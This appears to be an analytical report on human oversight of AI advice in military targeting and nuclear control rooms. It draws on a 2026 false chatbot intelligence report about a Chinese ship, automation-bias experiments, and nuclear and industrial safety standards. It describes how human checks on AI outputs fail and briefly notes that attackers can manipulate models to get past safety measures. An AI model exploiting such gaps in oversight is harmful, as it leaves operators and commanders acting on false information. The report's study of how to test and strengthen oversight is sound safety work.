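People catch some of a model's false outputs, but nobody seems to have measured how many a trained officer or reactor operator would catch on the job. The closest experiments used members of the public and military cadets, and gave them simple recommendations instead of a language model's fluent text. Whether people make fewer mistakes than models is even less clear, because the usual figures for human error don't measure the same things as those for models.

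### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report warned American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, reported that the warning was false and came from a chatbot. The story relies on four unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, has issued a statement on it.

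The error went through five steps, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* and other retellings describe them:

1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepted signals, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.
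3. The analyst did not notice the mistake, and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed teams prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined where the report had come from, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

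CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is also unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

At least two human checks failed. The analyst was in the best position to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest but missed the error, and the commanders then planned an operation without asking what the claim was based on. The officials' check worked because they went back to the evidence behind the report. Rereading the report, however carefully, would probably not have helped.

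Both sides of the argument between Anthropic and Khlaaf can use this case. People stopped the boarding, which supports Amodei's view that a system with human oversight is safer than a fully autonomous one. But aircraft took off on the advice of a chatbot, which supports Khlaaf's view that systems that only advise need to be as reliable as autonomous ones. The case favours Amodei only where there is time for a late check. Officials had a chance to look again while aircraft and boarding teams got into position, but an officer with a few minutes to approve a strike on a building would not have that chance.

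One near miss cannot show how often people catch such errors. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but they would not have known about false reports that nobody questioned.

### Why people accept a false output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a false output, as the analyst did, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator might make an error of omission if a model monitoring the instruments didn't report an open relief valve.

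Heavy workloads and short deadlines make supervisors more likely to miss false outputs and to make errors themselves. Some officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Checking a machine also takes effort. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from HFES, a professional society for people who study how humans work with machines, quotes a National Academies review of decades of research. The review found that people overseeing automation often have a poor understanding of what it is doing, perform badly when they have to step in, and gradually lose the skills they would need.

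Language models add another problem because their false statements are as fluent as their true ones. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that officers may defer too readily to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. Precise coordinates look carefully measured, even if they are a model's guess.

The ship report also no longer showed that it came from a chatbot, which would have given readers some reason to doubt it. Once the analyst had used AI to format the chatbot's reply, it looked like a document that military decision-makers are used to trusting, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The CIA has since produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Intelligence agencies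 still haven't settled how to source, check and label such material, as The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes.

A more accurate model can make its supervisors worse at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong in one output out of 10, and its wary supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 false ones get through. If a better model is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and its trusting supervisor catches only 10 per cent of the errors, nine get through. The better model is much safer overall, but its supervisor adds little protection, so an owner who counts on both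 is relying almost entirely on the model.

### Two opposite mistakes in air defence

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. People could have stopped the launches, but their organisation had taught them to trust the system, and the established practice of defaulting to its automated settings made them less likely to catch these failures.

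The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to choose one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable.

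Supervisors can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Let m be the share of a model's outputs that are false, c the share of false outputs that the supervisor catches, and f the share of true outputs that the supervisor wrongly rejects. If catching a false output leads to the right decision, the share of wrong decisions is

m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × f

A human supervisor reduces the total number of errors only by catching more false outputs than the number of true ones they wrongly reject. Suppose the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the supervisor catches half of its errors. If the supervisor also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the true outputs, the error rate falls to 4.4 per cent, but if they wrongly reject 5 per cent, it rises to about 7.3 per cent. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for the supervisor to help. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a supervisor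 who catches half the errors must wrongly reject fewer than about one true output in 2,000 to reduce the total.

This calculation counts every wrong decision equally. That would be a poor way to judge a targeting system, because wrongly striking a block of flats does far more harm than wrongly sparing a command post. An overcautious supervisor can be worth having in targeting, even if total errors rise. In air defence, however, wrongly rejecting a warning can be as deadly as wrongly accepting one.

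### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants had ten harder rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

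People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in 20 per cent of the rounds in which an AI advised them, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

Changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice may be right. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. When an AI advised them, people who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong.

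In 2025 the researchers and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, all advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
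| Changed it when the adviser was "still in testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The paper also gives higher overall rates of changed answers, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, but on either set of figures the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, and suggest that military education may be the reason. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, so they needed advice less, and their training might have helped simply by making them good at the task.

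The cadets took more notice of an adviser with a good test record, which is what an officer should do if the record predicts accuracy. In the experiment, however, "tested" advisers were as likely to be wrong as untested ones. A reassuring but false account of a model's testing could therefore mislead trained officers more than untrained people.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias directly in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Members of the public changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 9 per cent of these trials. If that is a share of all these trials, including those with correct advice, people followed a larger share of the wrong advice, about 18 per cent if half the advice was wrong.

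These experiments probably understate how much people rely on a language model at work. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the analyst in the ship case asked the chatbot first. The machine in the experiments gave only a label, while a language model also gives reasons. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that designs work best when they make users verify the output independently. But no lives depended on the participants' answers, and professional crews might take more care over a real aircraft.

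*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees. Several of CNN's sources thought younger intelligence analysts trusted AI too readily. The survey measured attitudes in civilian jobs, so it does not refute that view. But if senior officers resemble senior managers, sending a model's report up the chain of command may not bring it to more sceptical readers.

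### How long there is to check a target

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that US Central Command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, military software that combines data from many sources to help identify targets. They also cite a Pentagon figure of 13,000 strikes over 38 days (about 340 a day) and a book on Project Maven that gives a rate of 5,000 targets in one day.

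These totals are not enough to work out how long anyone spent on a target, because that also depends on how many people were checking. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The table uses both staff sizes, on the assumption that one person reviews each target on the day it appears and that everybody works a 12-hour shift without breaks and does nothing else.

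| Pace | One reviewer on duty at all times | 20 staff | 2,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 a day | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 71 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 4.8 hours |

If 20 people review 1,000 targets, each person has about 14 minutes per target. That might be enough to compare a building's description with a recent photograph, but probably not to trace an intercepted message to its source or watch who goes in and out. If two people had to review each target independently, each reviewer would have about seven minutes.

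The real times could have been much longer. Central Command may have had many more reviewers, and people may have examined some of the targets months before the war and used the model only to rank them. Outsiders can easily misjudge review times. Kahn and colleagues think, for example, that early accounts were probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to approve each person marked by Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If a commander accepts a label that is 80 per cent certain, a reviewer may spend an hour on the file and still approve it.

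More time also helps reviewers only if they have information the model lacks. Three US senators have cited public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this failure or the one in the ship case. If the reports are right, a reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated data would have found nothing wrong, even with more time.

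### Comparing models with human error rates

Work's argument for AI targeting rests partly on the claim that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. The figure probably comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied such incidents for the US military. It is a good reason to look for better ways of identifying targets, but it doesn't show how often crews misidentify them. Misidentification could have caused half of the casualties whether crews got one target in 20 wrong or one in 20,000.

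To calculate the crews' error rate, researchers would need to know how many identifications the crews made in total. They would also need to count the mistakes that hurt nobody, such as an attack on an empty house, and the deaths that no one investigated. Without those numbers, a developer who reports that a model misidentifies one building in 100 has not shown whether it is better or worse than a human crew.

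Nuclear engineers do have human error rates for particular kinds of task. SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts from one failure in 100 for a diagnosis, such as working out that a valve has stuck open. For an action, such as operating the right switch, it starts from one failure in 1,000. Analysts then multiply these figures to allow for the conditions:

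P(error) = nominal rate × factor for time × factor for stress × factor for instruments × …

An operator diagnosing a fault has an estimated base error rate of 0.01. High stress doubles that rate, and having barely enough time multiplies it by 10, so under both conditions the estimate is one in five. Missing or misleading instruments multiply the base rate by 50. With ordinary stress and an ordinary amount of time, a misleading lamp like the one at Three Mile Island would raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis to one in two, though extra time would lower it.

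SPAR-H's rates are estimates for risk calculations, not counts of operators' actual errors, but they give a rough benchmark for a model. A model that misdiagnosed one fault in 1,000 would have a tenth of a person's nominal error rate, and testers would need only about 300 trials without an error to show that its rate was no higher than a person's. But if most of those trials were routine, testers would learn little about how the model performs when a lamp is wrong. A person's estimated error rate can then rise to one in two, and a model that relied on the lamp might be wrong every time.

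A fair comparison would give people and models the same information and time to decide on the same cases, all with known right answers. The people should be a normal crew following its usual procedures, because operators and officers rarely work alone. Experimenters would also have to test the crew together with the model, since most buyers intend to use it that way and the formula for supervision shows that the pair can do worse than the model alone. They would report missed targets and faults separately from false detections, and routine cases separately from emergencies.

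Neither field seems to have such a comparison for language models. Alhazmi did not include human operators in his simulated chemical plant. Kahn and colleagues tested people, but they invented the AI's advice, so their experiment could not show how accurate a real model would be. Work's hypothesis that models would misidentify fewer targets than crews do remains unproven, as does the opposite view.

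### Hiding errors in ordinary work

Nuclear plants could probably compare human and model errors soonest, because their operators already train on simulators that record the true state of the equipment. Experimenters could simulate the same accidents with crews alone, a model alone, and crews with a model. In some runs, they would alter the model's report so that it listed an open valve as closed. They would measure how often crews caught the false report and how often they rejected a true one.

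The false reports would have to be rare. A crew that sees the model err in every second run will soon learn to check everything, but it wouldn't do so after months of correct answers. Researchers could slip false reports into routine training sessions over a year. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. With 100 hidden errors, the researchers would know the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

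Armed forces could do the same with old case files where the truth came out later. Some analysts would see a model's answer first, and others would first write down their own. The answer would reach some as a chatbot's reply with links to the evidence, and others as a formatted intelligence report. If analysts with 15 minutes and the original sources caught most of the errors, Anthropic's position would have good support. If they missed most of them, Khlaaf's objection would stand, even though The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and many other reports describe one error that people did catch.

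Existing records could partly answer this question without an experiment. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the ship case and the Minab strike. Investigators could also take a random sample of intelligence reports that analysts wrote with AI, including reports nobody had complained about, and check each against its original sources. That would show how many false statements analysts missed and how many of those influenced a decision.

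## What nuclear and industrial safety standards require

None of the main safety standards for nuclear and industrial plants requires a machine to be truthful. Engineers wrote them for instruments, relays and conventional programs. They require behaviour specified in advance, development that an inspector can trace, independence between layers of protection, and enough diversity that one mistake cannot defeat every layer. A language model inside a safety function would fail most of these requirements. The requirements mostly do not apply to a model that only advises people, although an operator who acts on bad advice can still damage the plant.

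### Specified behaviour

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety equipment in industry. Engineers who follow it first list a plant's hazards. For each hazard that needs a safety function, they write down what the function must do, such as "open the relief valve within two seconds if pressure exceeds 160 bar", and which safety integrity level it must meet. Testers then know exactly what counts as a failure, such as the valve still being shut three seconds after the pressure passes 160 bar.

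IEC 61508 treats software differently from hardware. Engineers can estimate how fast hardware wears out, but a software fault is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The standard therefore sets out methods for developing and checking software, which become stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A table in the 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults in a running system as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. This is not a general ban on learned models, because the entry covers only that use and developers can depart from a recommendation if they justify it.

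A language model that can only answer "open", "closed" or "unknown" could meet this kind of specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for free-form advice about a reactor.

IEC 61513 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to a nuclear plant's instruments and controls, and IEC 60880 covers software for the most important functions, such as shutting down the reactor. Engineers must keep this software simple and predictable, and show that it responds in time. They can make a language model's answers repeatable, but the model is far from simple. Longer answers also take more time to generate, so engineers would have to cap their length to guarantee a response time.

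### Traceable development

In the United States, federal quality-assurance rules known as Appendix B apply to safety-related equipment in reactors. Lee explains that the rules require a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of a system's logic and behaviour. In a conventional shutdown program, for example, an inspector can trace the line of code that compares the pressure with its limit to the requirement behind it and the test that checked it.

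The developer of a language model can keep records of the training data, the training program and the exact version of the finished model. Those records show how the developer made the model, but not which part of it carries out a given requirement. For example, an inspector could not point to the weights that make the model treat a hot discharge pipe as a sign of an open valve.

Lee tried to trace some of a model's knowledge in this way. After training a small Gemma model on about 1,000 questions and answers about boiling water reactors, Lee identified the six units in one of its last layers whose activity had changed most. Training had raised the model's score from 0.027 to 0.150 on a measure of how closely its wording matched the reference answers. The score fell only to 0.139 when Lee switched off all six units, so most of the improvement remained. The score also measures wording, not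 truth. Lee presents the method as a step towards nuclear-grade assurance, but it still falls far short of what an inspector can do with a conventional program.

### Independence between layers

IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets criteria for nuclear safety systems, and US regulations make a version of it mandatory. Under the standard, no single failure may stop a protective action, and redundant channels must be independent of one another and of the plant's ordinary controls. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers in safety systems, and Regulatory Guide 1.152 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how plant owners can use those criteria to satisfy NRC rules.

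One clause of IEEE 603 comes close to requiring truth. As far as is feasible, a safety system's inputs must come from direct measurements of the quantity that matters. A lamp wired to a valve's command signal, like the one at Three Mile Island, would not directly measure the valve's position. A language model's statement that the valve is closed would not be a direct measurement either, even if the model were very accurate.

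A plant could satisfy the independence rules by keeping the model outside the safety system and sending it copies of the instrument readings over a one-way link. The model could then send nothing to the equipment that shuts down the reactor, but operators could still read its answers and act on them using their own controls. At Three Mile Island, the operators themselves cut back the emergency cooling, and separating the machines would not have stopped them.

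### Diversity against common failures

Extra copies of a safety channel do not help if they all have the same fault. Suppose a reactor has four protection channels and shuts down when any two detect danger. Each channel misses one dangerous event in 100. The reactor fails to shut down when at least three channels miss the same event. If the misses are independent, this happens about four times in a million events. If all four channels use the same model and all miss the same events, it happens once in 100 events, about 2,500 times as often.

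This happened with conventional software on the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The backup navigation unit ran the same program as the main one, so both failed from the same error, less than a tenth of a second apart. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators point out that one AI system used at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them. If a supplier released a faulty update to a language model, operators at 20 plants could get the same wrong advice in the same week.

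A model could also add diversity. If it used sensors that the existing equipment does not, it might detect a fault that the equipment would miss. A plant owner would get that benefit only by keeping the existing equipment alongside the model.

### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) sorts possible uses into five levels of autonomy. The examples in the last column apply its definitions to a relief valve.

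| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | An operator reads the instruments |
| 1, insight | A person, with help that would not affect safety or control | A model finds the valve's purchase records |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out recommendations that could affect safety | A model recommends less emergency water because the valve is closed |
| 3, operation | The machine, under human supervision | A model cuts the water while an operator watches |
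| 4, fully autonomous | The machine, with no reliance on people | A model cuts the water with nobody overseeing it |

The NRC's plan distinguishes autonomy from automation. A reactor protection system is automated because it acts on its own when a reading crosses a fixed limit. An autonomous system learns from data what to do and when to do it. Plants have long relied on machines that act without people, so the new difficulty is that nobody has written down the rule the machine follows. The NRC says higher levels of autonomy may need closer scrutiny, but the plan sets no requirements for any level.

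In their joint paper, the three regulators rate AI by its autonomy and by how much its failure could affect safety or security. Where failure would matter a great deal, they distinguish outputs that people can verify before anyone acts on them from those that people cannot verify in a reasonable time. A maintenance plan for a safety system belongs to the first group, and the plant needs a robust way to check it for errors. For the second group, either the AI must work properly or a more robust safeguard must limit the damage. Advice during a reactor transient could fall into the second group even if a person formally makes the decision, because the operator may have no time to check it.

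The regulators acknowledge that existing standards were not written with AI in mind. For example, there are no specific standards for an AI assistant in a reactor control room. They would expect an operator who wanted one to identify the closest standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, work out where these do not fit, and find ways to manage the remaining risk. One way is to use conventional equipment to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range, so that people can trust the whole system without having to trust the AI. In some applications, they say, the consequences of failure may be so serious that a plant would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

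They also say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That is too sweeping, because the rule of three can give an upper bound on that probability for a frozen model, though plants rarely have enough representative accidents to test the model on.

The joint paper has no legal force in any of the three countries, and one regulator's approval of an AI system would not oblige the others to accept it.

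The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to examine the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, many of these guides are written for a person to perform a test or action. Most regulations, however, require only that someone or something complete the action, so an AI system could in principle do it. The guides on safety software were broadly adequate, though they might need additions for AI. Guidance for judging calculations made with AI was generally insufficient.

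In a few places the regulations restrict the method, calling for physics-based models to calculate emergency core cooling and metal's resistance to fracture. A learned model would have trouble meeting that requirement even if it predicted past data well. The requirement is sensible because operators most need these calculations for severe accidents, for which there is little data.

Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, described the current regulations as fairly flexible, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC still called them "generally sufficient" for AI in September 2026. Both statements are about whether the rules can accommodate AI, not whether a particular language model would satisfy them. The applicable rules also depend on the job. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National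 Laboratory, notes that the regulations for scheduling maintenance may differ from those for training staff, and that designing a plant would bring further requirements.

An NRC working group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists new rulemaking, leaving everything unchanged, and relying on AI standards from professional bodies among the least preferred options. The group favoured guidance for particular uses, such as monitoring equipment while the plant runs. Until that guidance exists, Dennis says, applicants and NRC staff will find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. The institute had also recommended a pilot programme and guidance on testing for rare events, which would help with some of the hardest questions about language models.

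International work has so far produced more shared experience than rules. The NRC takes part in technical exchanges through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. An IAEA network for operating plants, to which regulators, utilities and suppliers contribute, has a working group on AI. The NRC is also working with French and German experts on software that sorts and analyses written reports of events at nuclear plants, while specialists still make the judgements.

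Newer NRC documents may use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the new name, and NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it refers to the same technologies. The change does not indicate what any model in a plant can do.

### What plants use AI for

Nuclear plants mostly use AI for paperwork and monitoring equipment. PG&E, which runs the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced in 2024 that it would install AI software to search the plant's records. Machine-learning models that predict when a machine will need repair are older and more common in industry than language models. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that the nuclear industry had limited experience of AI in safety and security applications, and that much of the work was still research.

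No nuclear regulator appears to have approved a learned model to carry out a safety function such as shutting down a reactor. The nearest precedents are in monitoring. Dennis points to earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning, including one that reviewed ways to check instruments while a plant is running. If such a model misclassified a drifting sensor as sound, technicians might leave the sensor in a safety system, but the model would not operate the system itself.

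FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that the US Department of Energy used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. This use is much safer than advice during an accident, because reviewers have time to compare the application with the original analysis. But if they stop comparing carefully, a false statement about a valve could become part of the approved description of the plant.

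In another example from the three regulators, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine itself is not safety equipment, but if the recommendation is wrong, the turbine may trip more often and cause the reactor to trip too, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often. If those systems fail once in 10,000 demands, going from one trip a year to three would raise the expected number of failures from one to three every 10,000 years, even though the systems themselves had not changed.

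The NRC also uses AI itself, again mainly for routine work. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, wants to judge success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

### Advice from nine security agencies

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment, from dams to chemical plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

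They give two main reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can hallucinate, which gives operators false information on which to act. The agencies also list related dangers:

- A model may become less accurate as the plant changes and no longer resembles its training data.
- False alarms can distract operators and lead them into further mistakes.
- Operators who rely on a model may miss whatever it misses, and lose the skill of running the plant without it.
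- An attacker may manipulate the model or its data to get past safety measures.

The guidance allows for AI in plants. It describes learned models that spot anomalies or predict when equipment needs maintenance in the lower levels of plant control, and places language models mostly in business networks, where they may work on data copied from the plant. The agencies also accept AI recommendations that help operators decide. They advise plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to ensure that each process can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

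The agencies' most useful advice for the relief valve case is to train staff to check a model's output against other evidence. They mention vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and even a worker's own senses. If a model told an operator that the valve was closed, the operator could check the temperature of the discharge pipe or the acoustic sensor beside the valve. These checks test the model's report directly, however convincing its explanation is.

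The agencies' guidance is voluntary, and they cite no measured error rates for language models in plants, so it is better evidence of where officials place the burden of proof than of how often a current model would be wrong. Their sentence leaves open whether a model has in effect made a safety decision when an operator approves its recommendation within seconds.

### Standards written for AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have begun to fill the gap that the nuclear regulators describe with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains methods and risks but sets no binding requirements. It classifies each use of AI by how well engineers can assure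 the technology and by how the AI affects a safety function.

The first classification sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. Engineers know of no sufficient set of methods for Class III. A small learned model with a few numerical inputs might qualify for Class II. A language model giving free-form advice about a reactor looks much closer to Class III, because nobody can completely specify its correct behaviour.

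The second sorting is by use:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system, either deciding or only diagnosing | A model decides when to open the relief valve |
| B | A tool for developing the safety system | A model writes code for the valve's controller |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model changes set points and causes more shutdowns |
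| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough that it cannot affect it | A model drafts invoices on an isolated network |

This scheme is more helpful than a general ruling on language models because the same model can be acceptable at level D and unacceptable at level A. A model that only advises still has an indirect effect on safety if it can persuade an operator to cut emergency cooling, so a plant should not treat it as level D just because it has no direct connection to the cooling system.

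The report's introduction describes two problems with learning from data. A model can give too much weight to common conditions and overlook extreme ones that matter more for safety. And if it keeps learning after engineers have tested it, its behaviour gradually moves away from what they tested. Freezing the model solves the second problem but not the first. The report describes one safeguard, a supervisory function that keeps the whole system within safe limits, much like the validators and safety filters in process control.

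A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are to apply it alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the specification is finished, anyone designing a plant system has to work mainly from the older standards and the 2024 report.

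### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

European law comes closer than the engineering standards to requiring truthfulness. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life cycle. Developers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups or fail-safe plans.

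The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that protects equipment at a power station could be covered, but one that only searches the station's archives probably would not be.

The Act does not specify a level of accuracy. A plant owner also may not be able to learn from a developer's stated accuracy how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining, or how it performs in an accident.

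The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had come into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until December 2027, a European plant owner who wants a figure for an AI system's accuracy in accident conditions will have to require it by contract or rely on the sector's own regulator.

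### Do the standards keep out useful models?

People who want faster adoption can fairly complain that some requirements favour familiar technology over safer technology. By the NRC's method for estimating human error, people have about a one in two chance of misdiagnosing a fault when their instruments mislead them. A model that connected falling pressure with a hot discharge pipe might have identified the open valve at Three Mile Island. If rules keep such a model out of a control room and an accident follows, investigators may never list its absence as a cause.

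The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept part of this complaint. Their example is a machine that replaces a worker handling dangerous material in a sealed glove box. The risk that the machine damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the worker avoids. A regulator who looked only at the machine's failures would misjudge the overall risk.

Defenders of the standards can reply that many of the requirements were responses to accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged cables serving safety equipment that was meant to be independent, and the NRC later imposed stricter rules on keeping such equipment apart. The rule that control rooms must show the true position of relief valves followed the Three Mile Island accident. Before dropping either requirement for a language model,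 an engineer would need to explain what now prevents the same kind of accident.

Defenders of the rules have the better argument about models inside safety functions. Independence and diversity protect a plant against unforeseen faults, and language models have many of those. The rules also let owners add a model as an extra source of warnings while the conventional equipment keeps working. The critics' complaint is stronger when a guide is based on the assumption that a person must do a routine test, or when applicants cannot find out what evidence would be enough because there is no guideline.

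Both sides pay less attention to advice from AI, where the standards may be too weak. Safety standards cover the instruments that operators need after an accident, but they barely address AI-written text that interprets the readings. A plant could class a control-room assistant as ordinary office software because it sends no commands. Its operators would then have a carefully qualified pressure gauge next to a model whose false-answer rate nobody had measured, and the model's answer might be easier to read.

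In July 2026 the US NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules, including those on quality assurance, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the current regulations had not kept pace with new technologies and promised to remove "unnecessary conservatism". He expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The revision covers reactors in general, but the quality-assurance rules also require developers to trace the logic of safety software. If the NRC relaxed that requirement without asking for other evidence instead, a learned model would become easier to license but no more reliable.

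## What military rules require

US military rules require autonomous weapons to pass realistic tests, and some weapons also need approval from three senior officials. The rules set no limit on how often a model may misidentify a target, and the main directive does not cover a chatbot that advises an officer. A presidential order explicitly calls for truthful language models, but it mainly aims to keep political bias out of them.

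### Where armed forces use language models

Much of the military's use of AI is office work. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War aimed to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through a service called GenAI.mil. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes another project, in which AI will help manage the classification of military secrets.

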